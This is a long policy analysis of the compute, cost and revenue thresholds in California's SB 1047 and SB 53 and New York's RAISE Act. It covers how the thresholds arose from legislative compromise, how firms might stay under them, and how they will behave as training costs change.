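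One dollar of revenue above $500 million can bring a developer a full set of new duties the following January. When a rule starts abruptly at a certain size, some firms may stay just below that size, which economists call bunching. Brookings reports concerns that companies will keep their models slightly under 10^26 operations or restructure to stay under $500 million.

One of the best-known measurements of bunching comes from France, where many labor rules began to apply when a firm had 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and follow stricter layoff procedures. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to study these rules. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had more firms with just under 50 employees than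 this pattern predicts, and fewer with slightly more. They used the size of this difference to estimate how much firms were willing to give up to avoid the rules.

"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" found that French labor rules that start to apply at 50 employees cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. It put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained from the rules, while workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms lost. Later French research found much less bunching just below 50 employees in payroll records than in firms' tax filings, which suggests that some firms had simply misreported how many people they employed.

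Nobody can repeat this study for AI developers. It needs thousands of firms, and SB 53's upper tier probably has fewer than ten.

### Whether an AI lab would hold down its revenue

A rough calculation suggests that few labs would give up sales to avoid the upper tier. Suppose the extra duties cost $1.5 million a year and a lab keeps half of each additional dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Turning away $3 million in sales would cost it $1.5 million, the same as the duties, so staying under the threshold would save money only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $503 million. If the duties cost ten times as much, the range extends to $530 million.

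The incentive to stay below the revenue threshold matters little for successful AI labs because they grow so fast. A lab whose revenue goes from $300 million one year to $900 million the next never has a year near the threshold. Investors also tend to value young technology companies at a multiple of their revenue. At 20 times revenue, turning away $3 million in sales to stay below the threshold would reduce a lab's value by $60 million. A French manufacturer with 49 employees, by contrast, might stay that size for years at little cost.

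A lab would more plausibly delay a sale than refuse it. A lab on track for $501 million in revenue could start a large contract in January instead of December and stay in the lower tier for another year. Accounting rules limit this, because a company generally records revenue when it provides the service, not when it sends the invoice. The federal proposal would have made a brief drop below its thresholds less useful, because a company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed (Federal Register, 2024).

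Splitting a company is harder because the affiliate rule counts the revenue of any new company that the same founder controls. The rule has a gap if no one controls the original lab. The lab could give the new company's shares to its own shareholders and appoint a separate board, so the two companies would have many of the same owners but arguably no common control. Still, the legal and banking fees could easily exceed the cost of complying with the duties, and any license fees the new company paid for the lab's models would count as the lab's revenue.

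The affiliate rule can also hurt a genuine start-up. If a venture capital fund controls both a small lab and a large delivery company, the delivery company's revenue can put the lab in the upper tier, even though the lab has no right to spend that money on compliance.

Staying below the compute threshold is a better way to avoid the law, since it also avoids the lower tier's duties. A lab planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5 percent and probably lose very little capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using an existing model to help train a new one can save up to about ten times the compute. Enlarging a smaller trained model instead of starting from scratch saves 20 to 76 percent. SB 53 counts all of a developer's own training when it enlarges or fine-tunes a model, but not the compute that produced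 a separate model used as a teacher. These methods also save money, so a regulator could not easily tell whether a lab had chosen them to avoid the law.

### Cost and revenue compared as shields

Bommasani and colleagues warn against ordinary business measures, but they write that a threshold based on revenue or number of employees may be appropriate if a legislature wants to encourage new companies. They mention a federal wage law that exempts some businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping certain records. SB 53's threshold is a thousand times higher, so a company below it may be small only in comparison with Alphabet or Microsoft. LawAI, a research institute that commented on a draft of their report, also supports combining compute thresholds with exemptions and tiers of duties.

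SB 53 provides criteria for comparing the two kinds of test. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces the part of the law that lists what the department is to consider when it reviews the definitions. Under these criteria, a test is better if it is simple, developers can apply it before training, and outsiders can verify the result. The same part of the law describes the upper tier as meant for "well-resourced" developers, rather than those with high sales.

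| Question | SB 1047's cost test | SB 53's revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer know its status before training? | Only if it can forecast the run's operations and efficiency | Yes for the current year, but its status can change in January |
| How complex is the calculation? | Needs chip-hours and an average market price | Usually needs one figure from the accounts, plus a list of affiliates |
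| Can outsiders check it? | Prices yes, chip-hours only with access to records | Easily for public companies, with difficulty for private ones |
| Lab with no revenue and a $150 million run | Covered | Lower tier |
| Lab with no revenue and a $75 million run | Exempt | Lower tier |
| Rich company with a $75 million run | Exempt | Upper tier |

All three examples in the table assume a training run above 10^26 operations. They show that the cost test protects developers with small training budgets, and the revenue test protects those with small sales. A poor developer that trains cheaply is better off under the cost test, which exempts it completely. But the cost test also exempts a rich company that trains cheaply and does not need protection.

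Revenue is more predictable than training cost for most developers. A lab with $40 million in sales can be confident in October that it will still be in the lower tier in January. Under SB 1047, a lab planning a $95 million run could have found its model covered if chip prices rose before training began.

The financial test has only a limited advantage in outside checking. Alphabet and Meta publish audited accounts, but both companies are clearly above the $500 million threshold. The companies near the threshold are more likely to be private start-ups, which usually publish no accounts. A regulator would need their financial records, just as it would have needed training records under SB 1047, although an accountant could check the financial records more easily.

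A lab with no revenue is the hardest case for SB 53, because it may be better able to pay for a safety framework than a company with $600 million in sales and heavy losses. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a spending test, which would more closely fit the law's aim of covering well-resourced developers. This test could still exempt a university spin-off that trained a large model on donated computing time.

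## Reading the drafting record for signs of political compromise

Neither California bill had a financial test at first. Legislators added one to each after trade groups attacked it, so the tests may have been meant partly to win support. New York's bill began with a cost test, which was replaced with California's revenue test after the governor negotiated over the text.

Comparing a bill's successive versions can help separate these motives. The useful details are when a definition changed, who had asked for the change, what reason the author or a committee gave, and what else changed in the same amendment. A change is evidence of compromise only if it would have been less likely without political pressure. Compromise is a good explanation if a threshold rises soon after opponents complain, in an amendment that also drops audits and cuts fines, but a worse one if the same amendment adds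 audits. Stated reasons deserve some suspicion, because an author who makes a concession will usually prefer to call it an improvement, whether or not it is.

### SB 1047's change from "or" to "and"

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists twelve versions between February 7 and September 3, 2024. Four of them show how the bill's coverage changed.

| Version | Newly trained models covered | Rule for fine-tuned copies |
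|---|---|---|
| March 20 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Original developer responsible, however much others modify the copy |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Original developer no longer responsible above 25 percent of the original compute |
| June 20 | Same | New covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August 19 | Same | New covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

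The Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed the March version for a hearing on April 2. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had chosen 10^26 operations because no model had yet been trained with that many. The largest models had probably used about 10^25, and safety tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. The second route, for models with similar performance, was meant to keep the bill current as training became more efficient.

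A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what "similar performance" meant. It also argued that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that size was a poor guide to risk. The committee shared the first concern and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to clarify the definition.

The June 5 version removed the performance route and added the cost test, a month before the July revision that Context Fund criticized. Removing the performance route fulfilled Wiener's promise about clarity. The cost test responded to a separate complaint, that the bill would hurt start-ups, which the coalition had not raised in its objections to the definition.

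Wiener announced the cost test at a town hall event. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he said "we're not looking to cover startups" and presented the test as a way to stress that the bill applied only to the largest models. Opponents at that point included the trade association TechNet, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said the definition had always been aimed at an extraordinarily small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. If so, the cost test only made the original intention explicit.

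thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, disagreed. The blogger, who supported the bill, thought that lobbyists and false claims had bullied Wiener into a change that severely weakened it. The timing gives this some support, since the Senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1 without a cost test. But thezvi also hoped that the change would matter little in practice, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. The post welcomed most of the other June 5 changes, including the 25 percent rule and a clarification that developers did not have to shut down copies outside their control. Nearly all of these changes helped developers or made their duties clearer, which fits an effort to calm critics.

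The June 20 version is harder to explain as a retreat. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required outside audits from 2028 and removed the "limited duty exemption", which let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The committee reasoned that if models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky, it makes little sense to exempt some of them. But it kept the cost test, which also exempted some models above that amount.

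The state agency that would have been able to adjust the compute threshold could not have changed the cost test. The analysis acknowledges that legislators might have to step in if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous. Yet its summary presents the fixed dollar amount as the first reason why the bill was "not onerous". A committee that wanted to reassure start-ups would have had a much better reason to fix that amount so firmly than one concerned only with risk.

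### The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning

Amendments in August added the $10 million fine-tuning minimum. According to Calvin, they followed conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. The minimum's stated purpose was to protect the open-source ecosystem, which is unusually direct evidence of political compromise because it identifies the group that benefits.

The $10 million minimum did not come from an estimate of when fine-tuning becomes dangerous. In June, the Assembly committee had pointed out that a model's behavior can begin to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, whereas a leaked and possibly unreliable description of GPT-4 put its original training at 13 trillion. Fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens costs a tiny fraction of $10 million. The minimum is therefore easier to defend as a rule about who should be responsible for a modified model than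 about which modifications are risky.

Legislators made other changes in August in response to complaints. According to Calvin, they dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, because critics worried about excessive overhead. They also let developers specify their safety tests before releasing a model instead of before training it. But developers would have had to publish their safety protocols, and auditors would have faced binding rules and fines for misrepresentation. The amendments therefore made concessions on coverage and enforcement but added some public scrutiny.

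Anthropic's position changed with these amendments. KQED reported that the company wrote to Wiener in July that it could not support the bill without changes to "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules". Wiener told KQED, "I would not agree to amendments that would make it weak." After Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions, the company said the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, according to Fortune (2024). The complaint KQED quotes is about what developers would have to do, not which developers the bill should cover, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted the fine-tuning minimum.

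Fortune reports that Wiener answered critics of the bill by stressing that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes a different argument from Wiener, that focusing on "well-resourced developers" of the most powerful models was a sensible way to guard against risk. The cost test could serve both arguments, and Wiener's public statements don't show which mattered more.

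The tests did poorly at winning over opponents. OpenAI, Meta and Google remained public critics. Newsom then vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the most expensive models, a focus that came from the cost test meant to reassure critics.

### SB 53 before and after July 16, 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed the Senate 37 to 0 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He then added safety and transparency rules in July. The July 8 version defined a large developer only by the 10^26 threshold, with no cost or revenue test. Its findings stated that this threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars".

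Eight days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million, and Wiener agreed. In the same amendments, the committee appears to have deleted the finding about highly resourced developers, judging by how it renumbered the list. That would make sense, since it would be hard to justify a revenue test in a bill stating that compute alone identifies rich developers.

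One of the committee's two reasons for the new test is "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". But in the same analysis, Wiener and the sponsors say that the compute test reaches only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody names a small firm that it would have caught. Perhaps the committee wanted to protect small firms in the future, when a training run of that size would cost less. It may also have wanted to answer an accusation that critics had made against Wiener's bills for more than a year.

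The committee's other reason is that a second threshold would better define the bill's scope. It cites doubts raised in the California Report about using compute alone. This citation is selective, because the California Report also cautioned against revenue tests.

The committee credits Anthropic with the $100 million figure. Anthropic's proposed transparency framework, published on July 7, mentioned a revenue threshold of that size. It also suggested an alternative test of about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, which would have covered a well-funded lab with no sales. SB 53 adopted only the revenue test.

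Other amendments in the July package mostly made the bill stricter. They added yearly outside audits from 2030, required developers to disclose the thresholds at which they considered a capability dangerous, and lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50. They also set fines of up to $10 million for the worst repeated violations. This suggests that the July revenue test was not part of a general weakening of the bill. The test may have been accepted in exchange for stricter rules for everyone else, although the analysis does not describe it as a trade.

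The trade groups had not asked for it either. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted coverage to depend on a model's risk, and had specifically warned against bringing back SB 1047's compute-spending test. The Chamber of Progress attacked SB 53 for a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that the July 8 version did not contain. The group seems to have been thinking of the previous year's bill.

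### The September increase to $500 million

The September 5 version raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a September 11 hearing, listed this among changes made "to address opposition concerns". This is the clearest statement of a political motive for a financial test in either California bill.

The other changes on the list also favored developers. Legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered. They also made summaries of risks from internal use confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

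The July version would have imposed no duties on developers below its revenue threshold. The September version raised that threshold but also created the lower tier, which gave duties to some developers the July version would have exempted. The table shows the effect on three labs that have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Lab's revenue in the previous year | July 8 version | July 16 amendments | September 5 version |
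|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | All duties | No duties | Lower tier |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Lower tier |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties | Both tiers |

Only labs with revenue between $100 million and $500 million benefited from the higher figure, and possibly none of them had trained a model above the compute threshold. A lab with $40 million in revenue was worse off than under the July amendments. That change partly answered the trade groups' objection that the bill ignored small developers with powerful models, and it is sensible in terms of risk. The committee explains the two tiers as a way to put stricter duties on better-resourced developers while keeping basic requirements for all.

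The higher threshold did not help the companies with the most money to spend on lobbying, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all going to exceed $500 million in revenue by the time the law took effect. Lower fines and the end of mandatory audits helped them much more. If large companies drove the September amendments, the revenue figure was probably not their main concern.

### Who changed position

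The published lists of supporters and opponents are another way to check for compromise. If the revenue test was a successful concession, some opponents should have softened their positions after legislators introduced the test or raised its threshold.

| Organization | SB 1047, summer 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | Sponsors | Sponsors |
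| Anthropic | Wanted amendments, then cautiously favorable | Not listed | Support |
| OpenAI and Meta | Public critics | Not listed | Not listed |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had softened their position by July, before SB 53 had a revenue test. In their letter that month, they credited the bill's focus on transparency, compared with SB 1047. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million did not soften their position further, and they objected to it in their September letter. The committee warns that some groups may not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the previous week. But several more business groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, had joined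 the opposition since July.

Anthropic is the only major developer on either SB 53 list. In its September letter, the company praised the exemptions for smaller companies but spent more space on the duties themselves. It liked that SB 53 required disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and noted that it and other labs already did much of what the bill required. It also wanted to prevent competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. A company with that aim has no obvious reason to want a higher revenue threshold.

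OpenAI and Meta are not on the lists, but both were involved in the debate. Meta belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the bill unless amended. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European safety arrangements. The request was meant to avoid several sets of rules, an aim that became the main argument for changing New York's law.

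### New York's agreement with Governor Hochul

The RAISE Act passed both houses in June 2025 with its $100 million cost test. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it over the following months. In November, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced it would campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor.

According to press reports in December 2025, Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after industry lobbying and signed it only after legislators agreed to changes. Those changes, including California's revenue test, became the March 2026 chapter amendment.

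Other changes in the agreement favored developers. It cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also removed a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On those facts alone, the new test looks like another concession to the industry.

However, New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports and added the oversight office that large frontier developers pay for. An agreement designed only to please the industry probably wouldn't have made it fund a new regulator. The two states' laws have different duties and penalties but almost identical definitions of who is covered, which suggests that legislators particularly wanted the definitions to match.

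Hochul gave that reason publicly. In her signing announcement, she described the act as building on California's framework and creating a common benchmark for leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Eight days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws. A common argument for overriding such laws is that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of different rules, and that argument is weaker when two large states use the same definitions.

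Matching definitions also have practical benefits. If New York had kept its cost test, a start-up with an expensive frontier model and little revenue would have had every duty in New York but only the lower tier's duties in California. With matching definitions, it has to work out its status only once. This benefit doesn't depend on whether revenue is a good test, since a cost test in both states would have brought the same uniformity. But California's revenue test was already law when Hochul and the legislators reached their agreement.

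New York's choice is weak evidence that $500 million is the right figure, because its legislature copied the number from California rather than arriving at it independently.

California does not seem to have considered uniformity with New York when it chose the revenue test. The July and September analyses of SB 53 both compare the bill with the RAISE Act on incident deadlines, fines and the power to update definitions, but neither mentions that New York used a cost test. The July analysis cites New York as a reason to add audits, an apparent oversight, since New York's legislature had removed its audit requirement before passing the bill. California did look for ways to fit its law to future federal rules. By September, SB 53 let the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws or guidance that met certain conditions. The committee thought this could lay the groundwork for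 a national system of incident reporting.

### Whose approval the tests were meant to win

The vote counts suggest that both bills had enough support among legislators. SB 1047 had passed the Senate almost unanimously before it had a cost test. SB 53 had passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee 12 to 0 before it had a revenue test, and the Privacy Committee later approved it 10 to 0. The amendments may have kept the support of wavering members later, but there is no sign that either bill was about to fail in the legislature without them.

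The governors were the greater obstacle. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite its cost test, and Hochul withheld her signature until legislators agreed to rewrite the RAISE Act. Wiener had good reason in 2025 to draft with Newsom in mind. Newsom signed SB 53, but that version also had lighter duties, smaller fines and no audits, so it is impossible to tell how much the revenue test contributed to his decision. Of the three cases, only New York's provides strong evidence that a governor's demands changed the financial test.

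None of this rules out sound targeting. A legislator who wanted to regulate only a few leading labs could sincerely favor a high dollar threshold while knowing it would also calm start-ups. SB 53's two tiers are the best example, because they gave the opposition a higher threshold and still extended basic duties to developers below it. The case that SB 1047's $10 million fine-tuning minimum was about risk is much weaker. The cost test falls between the two. It could have excluded models that were no longer near the frontier, but the Assembly committee knew that some of those models might be dangerous and had other ways to adjust the bill's scope.

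### Why $500 million

Nobody involved appears to have published a reason for choosing $500 million instead of $250 million or $1 billion. The September analysis explains the increase only by reference to the opposition, and the extracts it quotes from opposition letters contain no request for that figure or any other. A request might have appeared in a passage the committee left out, or someone might have made one in a meeting.

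SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold has possible precedents. California's 2023 law on climate-related financial risk applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the figure was already familiar in Sacramento. SB 1047 also used $500 million, but as the amount of damage that made certain harms critical. Neither analysis of SB 53 connects its revenue threshold to either measure, and drafters may have just picked a round number high enough to settle a disagreement. Letters exchanged among Wiener's office, the governor's staff and the companies from July 16 to September 5 could show who proposed the threshold.

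## Projecting how the tests behave as training gets cheaper

The laws set their thresholds as fixed numbers, but the cost of training keeps changing. Training gets cheaper when an operation costs less or when a developer needs fewer operations to build a model with a given ability. Both have happened over the long run. Meanwhile, leading developers have spent more and more on their largest training runs. Each of these trends affects the compute, cost and revenue tests differently.

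### Three trends behind falling costs

Suppose the largest training run of one year takes 10^26 operations at $1 per 10^18 operations, for a total of $100 million. By the next year, spending on the largest run has tripled, the price of an operation has fallen by 35 percent, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with a sixth of the operations. The new largest run costs $300 million and takes about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A developer that only wants to match the previous year's model needs about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which cost about $11 million, or about a ninth of the cost of the original run.

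These rates are close to the best published estimates. The tripling comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which measures spending as the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking equipment in the cluster used for the largest run. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Scharre finds that the cost of the final run was doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. A developer can use a cluster for many runs, so its purchase price is much higher than the cost of any one run.

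Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so the evidence from 2026 is indirect. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That is consistent with spending on large runs continuing to grow, although companies also use these sites to serve customers.

The same studies can be used to estimate how fast the price of an operation has fallen over the long run. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grew 4.6-fold a year. Spending grew threefold, so cheaper operations and longer runs together account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. The price therefore fell by at most 35 percent a year, unless runs became shorter. Scharre puts the doubling time of compute at seven months, which, combined with the growth in cost, implies that the price fell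 by about 30 percent a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines many tests of AI ability to put older and newer models on a single scale, even if they never took the same test. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that each year developers need about a sixth as many operations to reach the same ability. The estimate depends on knowing how much compute each model's training used, and Anthropic says outsiders have typically overestimated this for its models. If the overestimates have grown over time, the true rate of improvement is higher than sixfold.

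Scharre uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every eight to nine months. Combined with cheaper hardware, that makes a given level of capability about 1,000 times cheaper to train in five years. With the sixfold estimate and a 35 percent annual fall in the price of an operation, the same drop in cost would take just over three years.

| Trend | Scharre's 2024 figures | 2025 estimate | Evidence from 2026 |
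|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an operation | Falls about 30 percent a year | Falls at most 35 percent a year (Epoch AI) | Rental prices rose for most of the year |
| Operations needed for a given capability | Fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year | Fall by a factor of about 6 a year (Ho and colleagues) | Anthropic credits better algorithms with much of its progress |
| Spending on the largest run | Grows 2.3-fold a year | Grows threefold a year (Epoch AI) | Record single-site capacity grows 3.3-fold a year |

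### Chip rental prices in 2026

The table shows the trend in hardware purchase prices, but SB 1047 used rental prices, which rose for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers of computing power each month and checks their answers against transactions. In its index, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For a 16-bit training run at 40 percent of peak speed, that increase raises the rental cost of 10^26 operations from $118 million to $163 million.

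The cost test would have come close to changing the outcome in October 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, the middle half of one-year contract prices that month ran from $1.45 to $1.95. The low end was one cent above the $1.44 break-even price for the 16-bit H100 run. By March the range had risen to $2.00 to $2.70.

Advertised prices rose too, except for old chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the rates that 75 providers post. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median on-demand rate for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 through 2023, including the H100, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The set of listings changes from month to month, and a newer chip does more work per hour, so the increase for the newest generation overstates the rise in the price of an operation.

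H100 rents rose, although until late 2025 most of the market had expected them to drop as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips became available. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Memory chips also became several times more expensive, which led server makers to raise their prices and some cloud companies to delay new clusters. Customers renewed some H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

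Most of this new demand was for running models. Under SB 1047, the cost assigned to a training run would therefore have depended partly on how many people were using chatbots and agents when the run started.

Prices may have begun to fall again late in the year. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from The Information, describes a sudden oversupply. *AI* (Parekh 2026), a newsletter post from the end of November, reports that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips by about 29 percent and that Anthropic was returning chips. If October's H100 price of $2.74 fell by the same percentage, a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations would still cost about $135 million. The price would have to fall 47 percent from its October level before such a run failed the cost test.

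One year of rising rents shows that a steady fall isn't a safe assumption for a five-year projection. The long-run downward trend could still continue, since chips keep improving and shortages can end.

### How the cost test drifts

When a law requires both a number of operations and a dollar value, the two together set an effective compute line, which is the number of operations a run must exceed to meet both tests:

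effective line = the larger of 10^26 and D ÷ p

D is the dollar threshold and p is the price of one operation. At about $2 per H100-hour, p in the earlier 16-bit example is $1.40 per 10^18 operations. In the next table, D stays at $100 million and p halves twice.

| Price of 10^18 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations | D ÷ p | Effective line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.40 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
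| $0.70 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.35 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

At first the cost test has no effect, because any run above 10^26 operations already costs more than $100 million. Once the price falls below $1.00 per 10^18 operations, the cost test determines which models are covered, and each further halving of the price doubles the compute a run needs to meet it. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs $280 million at the starting price and $140 million after the first halving, so SB 1047 would have covered the model in both cases. After the second halving the run costs $70 million, and the same model would have been exempt.

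A long fall in prices would have exempted larger models from the bill, but the price rises of 2026 would not have brought any smaller ones under it, because the effective compute threshold could not fall below 10^26 operations.

A developer can move from the first row of the table to the second by switching to 8-bit training, without waiting for market prices to fall. Blackwell chips also support 4-bit formats, which could halve the cost again if developers learn to train large models that way without losing much quality.

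SB 1047 would have raised its dollar thresholds each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index, further increasing the amount of compute needed to meet the cost test. If inflation averages 3 percent, $100 million becomes $116 million after five years. If the price of compute also halved twice in that time, a fall of about 24 percent a year, the cost test would be met above 3.3 × 10^26 operations, compared with 2.9 × 10^26 without the inflation adjustment. If the price fell 30 percent a year, the adjusted figure would be 4.9 × 10^26.

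Adjusting the cost threshold for inflation makes sense if the aim is to exempt developers below a certain real budget. It is a poor way to keep covering the same models, because the consumer price index mostly reflects the prices of things like rent and food. To keep the effective compute threshold at 10^26 operations when the price reached 35 cents per 10^18 operations, the legislature would have had to lower the cost threshold to $35 million.

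If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, the number of covered models can increase even while the effective compute threshold rises about 30 percent a year. The models that fall outside the tests come from developers that spend less than $100 million on a run but get more operations for their money each year.

### How a running total behaves

A test based on total spending to date is less sensitive to falling prices than a test of annual spending. If a law covered every developer that had spent more than $100 million in total on training compute, a lab spending $40 million a year would become covered in its third year and stay covered even if it later stopped training. An annual test with the same threshold would never cover this lab.

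When operations get cheaper, a lab takes longer to reach the $100 million threshold only if it responds by spending less. Inflation shortens that time, because the same inflation-adjusted budget adds up to $100 million sooner.

The running total in the original RAISE Act had no inflation adjustment, and falling prices could have slowed its growth because only frontier models counted toward it. If the price of training halved, the $7 million distilled model in the earlier example would cost $3.5 million, which is below the act's minimum, so it would no longer count. A company that kept distilling models of this size would stop adding to its total, but its earlier spending would still count.

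### How a fixed revenue line behaves

Neither California nor New York adjusts the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, the threshold would be worth about $431 million in today's money after five years. A company whose sales only kept pace with prices could therefore enter the upper tier.

Growth in the AI market matters much more. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that AI revenue had recently been growing roughly threefold a year, about as fast as spending on the largest training runs. At that rate, a lab with $40 million in revenue in 2026 would take in $1.08 billion in 2029 and enter the upper tier in January 2030. At 50 percent a year, it would enter in January 2034. The leading labs passed the $500 million threshold long ago. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter in early 2026,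 an increase of $500 million in annualized revenue roughly every three days.

Revenue can also stall while use keeps rising. Phillips reports that token prices plunged in 2026 because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. An economist at the payments company Ramp said the businesses using AI the most were slowing their spending the most.

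Suppose a lab's token price falls by two-thirds while it sells two and a half times as many tokens. Its revenue drops by 17 percent, so it could leave the upper tier even though its models are used far more. This weakens the best risk-based argument for a revenue test, which is that revenue roughly tracks how widely people use a model.

The revenue threshold stays the same as training gets cheaper, but once the price has halved twice, more labs with low sales could afford to train a frontier model, and they would all start in the lower tier. The revenue test probably keeps very few companies out of the upper tier today. By 2031 it could keep out many more, which would make the test more useful to small firms but leave more developers of very large models without a published safety framework.

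### Why more models cross a fixed compute line

A lab that spends $60 million on its largest training run can buy 4.3 × 10^25 operations at $1.40 per 10^18, or 1.7 × 10^26 at 35 cents. That price drop would make the lab a frontier developer under SB 53 even if its budget stayed the same, while SB 1047's cost test would still exempt it.

Performing 10^26 operations is already a small job for the largest data centers. Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, opened in August 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed in 16-bit training, it would have needed 29 days to perform that many operations. If the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since then, the largest site at the end of 2026 could do it in less than two days.

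*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted two models above the threshold of 10^26 operations in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, it forecast between 103 and 306. By these forecasts, lowering the threshold tenfold would slightly more than double the number of models above it.

To make its forecast, Epoch AI first projected the compute of each year's largest training run from spending, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, adjusting for how many developers stay close to the frontier. Finally, it projected how many notable models developers would release each year and drew that many models at random from the distribution.

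Its three scenarios differ in spending, in the total number of models and in how many of them come close to the largest run.

| Epoch AI scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | About $1 trillion |

The two forecasts roughly agree. Assuming steady growth between the figures in Epoch AI's median scenario gives about 120 models at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. The median scenario continues past trends almost unchanged, although Epoch AI reduced its spending assumptions after finding that the original ones would require an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030.

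### How the forecasts compare with later evidence

There is no public count of models above 10^26 operations, but partial evidence suggests the total at the start of 2027 will be below the median forecast of 30. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold. If other leading labs are similar, the total will probably be closer to the conservative scenario's 10 than to 30.

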